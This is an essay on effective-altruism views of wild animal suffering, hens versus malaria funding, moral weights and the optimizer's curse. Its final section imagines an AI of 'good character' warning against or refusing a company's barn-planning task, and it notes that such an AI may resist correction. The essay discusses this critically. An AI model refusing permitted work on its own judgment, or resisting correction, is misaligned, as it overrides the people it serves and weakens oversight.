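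Another reader, Magnus Vinding, pointed out that "suffering predominates" could mean either that there is more suffering than happiness or that the suffering matters more. Someone who thinks that no amount of happiness can make up for the worst agony could accept that most wild lives are happy and still consider nature a disaster. Freitas-Groff replied that the paper was only about the amounts of suffering and happiness.

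Brennan has been agnostic for years about whether nature contains more suffering or more happiness. On the 2018 panel, they said they didn't know and would need far more information to have an opinion. They thought many arguments for net suffering depend on the assumption that dying is extremely bad, or that animals experience the risk of predators as a human would.

Brennan's *Linkpost for July* (2026) summarizes a Wild Animal Initiative article on how wild animals die. Among land vertebrates, adults of large species seem most likely to die because of humans, through hunting or vehicle collisions, while juveniles and members of small species mostly die from predation. Insects seem to die mostly from parasites and predators, and there is too little research on fish to say. According to the entry, people who think wild lives are bad often assume slow and painful deaths, "but the evidence for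 that claim is slight". Brennan adds that predation "seems to me to be a quick death, at least sometimes".

That modest claim is probably right for a mouse caught by an owl. It is less reassuring about insects, which greatly outnumber vertebrates, because a parasite can take days to kill its host. A quick death also doesn't make a life good if the animal died before it could enjoy anything. And if Brennan is right that agony is as bad for an animal as for a human, even a small share of slow deaths could matter a great deal.

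In the same linkpost, Brennan summarizes a *Biology & Philosophy* paper that reaches an equally uncertain conclusion. When animals have huge numbers of young, many may die before they become sentient, and the survivors may live long enough for their happiness to outweigh the suffering of the others. In the example above, if 90 of the 99 die before they can feel anything, only nine suffer. At 2 units each, that is 18 units of suffering, compared with the survivor's 100 units of happiness.

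To replace these invented numbers with real ones, researchers would have to measure how wild animals feel. *Measuring Wild Animal Suffering*, from Faunalytics, an organisation that publishes research for animal advocates, summarizes a paper on how researchers might do this but doesn't name its author. The paper may be the review of measurement methods that Brennan's team finished in 2017, but there isn't enough evidence to credit it to Brennan.

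The paper surveys methods developed for domestic and captive animals. In a choice test, for example, researchers observe which conditions an animal picks or how hard it works for a reward. The author lists 13 limitations of such research but thinks careful researchers can deal with them. One limitation is that animals may prefer familiar conditions even when these are worse for them. Stress hormones are also ambiguous, because cortisol rises both when an animal is in danger and when it prepares for something good. Signs of chronic stress might be more informative but are difficult to measure. Since nobody can develop a separate test for every wild species, the author suggests studying a few in detail and generalizing from them.

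### Changes that last and can be undone

Without such measurements, large changes to wild populations are risky. Reducing the number of mice in a forest prevents suffering if their lives are bad but destroys happiness if they are good. This is a strong reason to prefer reversible interventions, which people can stop quickly if they turn out to be a mistake.

In August, Brennan summarized Wild Animal Initiative's proposal that a good intervention should also be persistent, meaning that it keeps working without active maintenance. This is important because there are so many wild animals. A charity that has to treat each new generation can help only as many animals as it can pay for every year, and the benefit ends when funding runs out.

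The goals of making an intervention reversible and making it last tend to conflict. Wildlife contraception that needs regular doses is easy to reverse because managers can stop giving it, but its effect wears off without them. Wiping out a parasite species would have a lasting effect, but nobody could undo it.

Brennan's summary gives two kinds of intervention that might do both. One is to avoid causing irreversible changes, such as climate change or extinctions. Choosing not to destroy a species doesn't commit us to maintaining it, and later generations who know more about its welfare can still change their minds. So even people who suspect that wild lives are bad have a reason to oppose extinctions, at least for now.

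The other is the gene drive, a genetic change that an animal passes to nearly all of its offspring, rather than the usual half or so. This means the change can spread from a few released animals through a whole population over many generations.

It is easier to see why a change made by a gene drive would persist than why it would be reversible. Scientists might release a second drive to overwrite the first, or design a drive that dies out after a set number of generations. But the second drive would have to work in the wild as planned, and a drive that dies out would be less persistent. The summary claims only that "many uses" of gene drives meet both conditions, and driving a species to extinction clearly would not.

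Brennan's own examples from 2018, such as keeping cats indoors, are much less ambitious. An owner can easily reverse that decision, but it protects birds only while the cat stays inside.

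## Animal advocacy beside global poverty and existential risk

Brennan writes as an animal advocate but doesn't seem to have published a ranking of animal welfare, global poverty and existential risk. In the linkposts for April, June, July and August 2026, Brennan filed 31 entries under existential risk, 12 under global poverty and 9 under animal advocacy. These counts are weak evidence of Brennan's priorities. The existential risk entries include pieces on why chatbots write so strangely and on whether an AI wrote a papal encyclical, so their number mostly reflects how much people are publishing about AI.

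Brennan's donations don't settle the matter either. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Brennan says they have given away 10 percent of their income throughout their working life, except in two financially bad years, but doesn't name the recipients. They do write that "there are people who would be dead if not for me", so at least some of the money presumably went to charities that save human lives.

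In *EA Dedicates* (2022), Brennan sorts effective altruists by how committed they are rather than by cause. "Dedicates" are people who justify everything they do, even rest and hobbies, by how it helps them improve the world. Brennan compares them to monks, whom a religion needs even though most believers shouldn't join them. A dedicate who doesn't burn out will usually do more good than a similar person with other commitments, because money given to cancer research can't also go to farmed animals. Money given to malaria charities can't go to farmed animals either, but Brennan doesn't say which of these two causes should come first. Brennan's examples of jobs for dedicates include negotiating with companies over farmed animals and technical research on AI safety.

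Brennan comes closest to ranking causes in *The Best Product Of The EA Movement Is The EA Movement*, a blog post that seems to date from 2021. They call it important to eliminate factory farming, protect children from malaria and prevent pandemics, but say two things matter more. One is dealing with "Cause X", a still unidentified problem that is more important than any effective altruists now work on. The other is getting through the "hinge of history", a time when humanity is unusually likely to go extinct or has unusual influence over its own future.

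Brennan argues for Cause X by pointing to Aristotle, who thought hard about ethics and still missed moral catastrophes all around him, including slavery. Brennan doesn't claim to be smarter than Aristotle, so they expect to be missing something equally obvious. This puts an unknown problem above all the known ones without ranking the known ones against each other. The post doesn't place existential risk above animals. One of Brennan's examples of a hinge is the creation of a superhuman AI, but pandemics are in the lower group with factory farming, and Cause X could itself concern animals. One reader suggested in a comment that it might affect beings who can't speak up for themselves on the English-language internet, a description that fits insects.

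In the post, Brennan recommends work on chickens, arguing that people will handle a future crisis better if they have practised on problems where they can see their mistakes. A charity can measure malaria rates or count how many chickens are better off after a year of campaigning. Someone trying to prevent nuclear war can see whether a bill passed, but not whether it made war less likely.

Even work that can be measured is sometimes measured badly, though. In June 2026, Brennan reported that GiveWell had stopped funding Dispensers for Safe Water after discovering that it reached 40 to 70 percent fewer people than its own monitoring suggested. Brennan wrote that charity evaluators are rigorous about whether a programme works in principle but can be "pretty vibes-y" about how well anyone is carrying it out. Chicken campaigns have the further problem that advocates can count the hens that leave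 cages but can't directly measure how much better those hens feel.

### Chickens or malaria

Other effective altruists do rank the causes. Ariel Simnegar argues that animal welfare should get most of the funding aimed at present-day problems, even if we heavily discount animals' welfare relative to humans'. The argument depends on how many animals a dollar can reach and is easiest to follow with numbers. The figures here are invented, except for the moral weights, which are Rethink Priorities' estimates.

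Suppose a malaria charity saves a child for $5,000, and the child lives another 60 years. If a decent year of human life counts as half the human welfare range, the charity produces 60 × 0.5 = 30 units of good, or 6 units per $1,000.

Now suppose that $1,000 spent persuading companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens gives hens a total of 10,000 years outside cages, and that leaving the cage improves a hen's life by a tenth of her welfare range. Using Rethink Priorities' median welfare range of 0.332 for chickens, the campaign produces 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.332 = 332 units, about 55 times as much as the malaria charity.

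| Change to the assumptions | Units per $1,000 for hens | Compared with malaria |
|---|---|---|
| None | 332 | 55 times as much |
| Companies break half their promises | 166 | 28 times as much |
| Leaving the cage helps a tenth as much | 33 | 5.5 times as much |
| A hen's weight is a tenth of the median | 33 | 5.5 times as much |
| All three | 1.7 | about a quarter as much |
| Only the weight changes, to Rethink Priorities' 5th percentile (0.002) | 2 | a third as much |

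Simnegar's point is that a heavy discount for animals isn't enough by itself to put the malaria charity ahead. The campaign does more good at any weight above 0.006. But a weight near the bottom of Rethink Priorities' own range reverses the result, and so do several pessimistic assumptions combined. The weight is also by far the most uncertain input. Estimates of how many companies keep their promises might be wrong by a factor of two or three, whereas Rethink Priorities' 5th and 95th percentiles for chickens differ by a factor of more than 400. Critics who share Kaufman's doubts about who produces these weights can reasonably say that the result mostly reflects the weight assumed.

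Even a large advantage per dollar wouldn't show that animals should get most of the money. Brennan points out that a donation pays for whatever a charity couldn't have afforded without it, and well-run charities fund their best work first. If the best campaigns already have enough money, the next million dollars may do much less than the last million did. A funder would have to know how quickly the 55-fold advantage shrinks as spending grows.

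Brennan also passed on a statistical reason for suspicion in April, from a Forum post about the "optimizer's curse". Charities that look best tend to turn out worse than expected, because donors are more likely to pick a charity that has been overestimated.

Suppose two charities each do 10 units of good, but each estimate is equally likely to be 5 too high or 5 too low. If the errors are independent, there is a three-in-four chance that at least one charity is estimated at 15. A donor who picks the charity with the higher estimate expects 12.5 units on average but gets 10. If both estimates always err in the same direction, the donor expects 10 on average, which matches the good the charity does.

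In Brennan's summary, the curse is therefore weaker when donors choose between malaria nets and malaria vaccines than when they choose between malaria vaccines and AI safety research. Choosing between hens and malaria is presumably more like the second case, since a mistake about how much hens feel affects only one of the estimates. The 55-fold figure deserves a discount for this reason, though the curse doesn't determine how large the discount should be. It seems unlikely to eliminate an advantage that size unless the estimates are very noisy.

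Work on existential risk further complicates the comparison because it may have a small chance of doing an enormous amount of good. Someone who goes only by averages will prefer a 1-in-1,000 chance of a million units of good to a certain 500, since the gamble is worth 1,000 on average. A risk-averse person may take the 500. In *AMA*, a question-and-answer session with Rethink Priorities' Worldview Investigation Team, one researcher said that adding some risk aversion pointed towards spending most resources on animals, and sometimes on global health, even with assumptions relatively favourable to existential risk work. This had persuaded the researcher that animal work was more robustly good than they used to think.

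The researcher didn't know how much risk aversion is right and leaned, in theory, towards going by averages. The result also isn't independent support for the hen calculation, because it comes from the organisation that produced the moral weights.

### Giving across causes

One of Brennan's June entries summarizes an argument by Marcus Davis, a co-founder of Rethink Priorities, against choosing a cause first and then looking for the best charity within it. Suppose three poverty charities each do 10 units of good per dollar, while three animal charities do 1, 1 and 16. The poverty charities have the higher average, 10 to 6, so a donor who picks a cause first will choose poverty and miss the best charity.

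Davis also thinks the boundaries between causes are very arbitrary. Another June entry gives this some support. It describes a new way of classifying charities, developed by AIM, an organisation that helps people start charities. Two charities that lobby governments on different issues may have more in common than two that help wild animals. AIM also distinguishes charities that mostly have to carry out a task well, such as handing out bednets, from those that have to persuade people who may resist, such as campaigners for tobacco regulation. Cage-free campaigns belong in the second group, so a donor who knows how to judge bednet programmes may be poorly prepared to judge cage-free campaigns.

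The optimizer's curse is a reason for caution here. If estimates within a cause share more of their errors, comparisons within that cause are more trustworthy, and a donor should double-check an outlier like the charity that scores 16. But this doesn't justify ignoring the charity because it belongs to a different cause.

Brennan does not say whether Davis's argument is right. In their own account of the movement, people usually choose a broad cause based on its importance, which is more or less the habit Davis criticizes.

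Rethink Priorities has built the Cross-Cause Fund for people who want to give to several causes. According to Brennan's summary, donors answer questions about their values and their beliefs about the world, and their answers determine how each donation is divided between effective funds. Brennan's only comment is that if things get "any more meta", the movement will end up in *Inception*, the film about dreams inside dreams.

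The fund makes it easier to act on a view about moral weight, but the donor still has to come up with one. In the hen example, a donor who chose 0.332 should give to different places than one who chose 0.002. Many people have no settled view and will have to guess, and a precise allocation could make the guess look better founded than it is.

### When the largest effects are unknown

All these comparisons count the effects we can estimate. In July, Brennan linked to a Forum post about what to do when we can't estimate the most important effects. Brennan's example is a reform that helps farmed animals now but makes the animal movement less popular, and so makes animal farming less likely to ever end. If the second effect is real, it could easily outweigh the first.

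According to Brennan's summary, a good intervention should still look good after counting harmful side effects that are reasonably certain. The case for it shouldn't rest entirely on invented numbers, tiny probabilities or the choice of which past cases to compare it with. It should also leave less room for surprises, so people should be able to test it and stop it if it goes badly, and its success shouldn't depend on a long chain of causes.

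A cage-free campaign does fairly well by these standards. The chain from campaign to result is short, since a company makes a promise and then changes its suppliers, and advocates can check whether it did. They can stop campaigning at any time, though a farmer who has rebuilt a barn probably won't put the cages back. The principles are more useful for picking an animal charity than for ranking causes, because a donor needs a moral weight to compare helping hens with preventing malaria, but not to decide that a hen is better off outside a cage.

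The principles also don't resolve the worry in Brennan's own example, where nobody knows whether cage-free eggs bring the end of animal farming closer or delay it by making shoppers comfortable. Because the harm isn't "sufficiently certain", the principles leave it out, which in practice treats an effect of unknown size as zero. This may be the best anyone can do, but it favours problems with quick, visible results over existential risk, where testing is hard and the chain of causes is often long. That is a serious drawback for anyone who agrees with Brennan's 2021 post that most of the good we can do lies in the future.

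### Animals in the long-term future

Longtermists, who think that improving the far future is a moral priority, have mostly focused on humans. Browning and Veit (2025) object in *Longtermism and Animals* that animals matter too under almost all moral theories. This omission is more serious if the aim is a good future, not just a long one. If humanity survived for another million years and kept farming chickens as it does now, preventing extinction would also preserve factory farming. Brennan's June linkpost includes a report that longtermists have been focusing less on extinction and more on how well the future goes.

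Brennan has said little about where animals fit into this. In a footnote to *Moral Circle Expansionism*, they reject the usual explanation that longtermism comes from caring about future people's interests, and promise to discuss it in a later post. Elsewhere they joke that one open question is whether cultivated meat will arrive before an AI kills all humans, "thus solving factory farming permanently".

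The Sandcastles Blog article that Brennan linked to in August discusses a less drastic way for AI to affect animals. It favours AIs of good character over obedient ones. Brennan's summary includes the argument that humans, and perhaps AIs, rarely approve of cruelty after moral reflection. As evidence, it adds that Claude, which Anthropic trains for good character, tends to care more about animals than ChatGPT and other models trained to do what the user wants.

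Claude and ChatGPT differ in many ways besides character training, so a difference in their responses doesn't show that character training caused it. A model that expresses concern for chickens in conversation might also behave differently when a company asks it to plan a barn. A better test would be to train two copies of one model that differ only in their character training, then give both the same farming tasks.

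Most people who reject cruelty after thinking about it still buy factory-farmed meat. An AI that learned its values from human writing could learn both to reject cruelty and to make an exception for farmed animals. Good character also makes an AI less obedient, which is dangerous if its values turn out to be wrong and it resists correction.

Suppose the training works anyway, and a chicken company asks an AI to fit as many birds as possible into a barn. An obedient AI would produce the plan, while one with good character might warn that the birds will go lame, suggest fewer birds, or refuse. But a company that dislikes the answer can switch to a more obedient model, and if its competitors switch first, it will be under pressure to follow. This is the collective action problem that Bollard describes for cages. One well-behaved AI would protect few chickens unless other AIs behaved similarly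 or the law limited what a farm could do with the plan.
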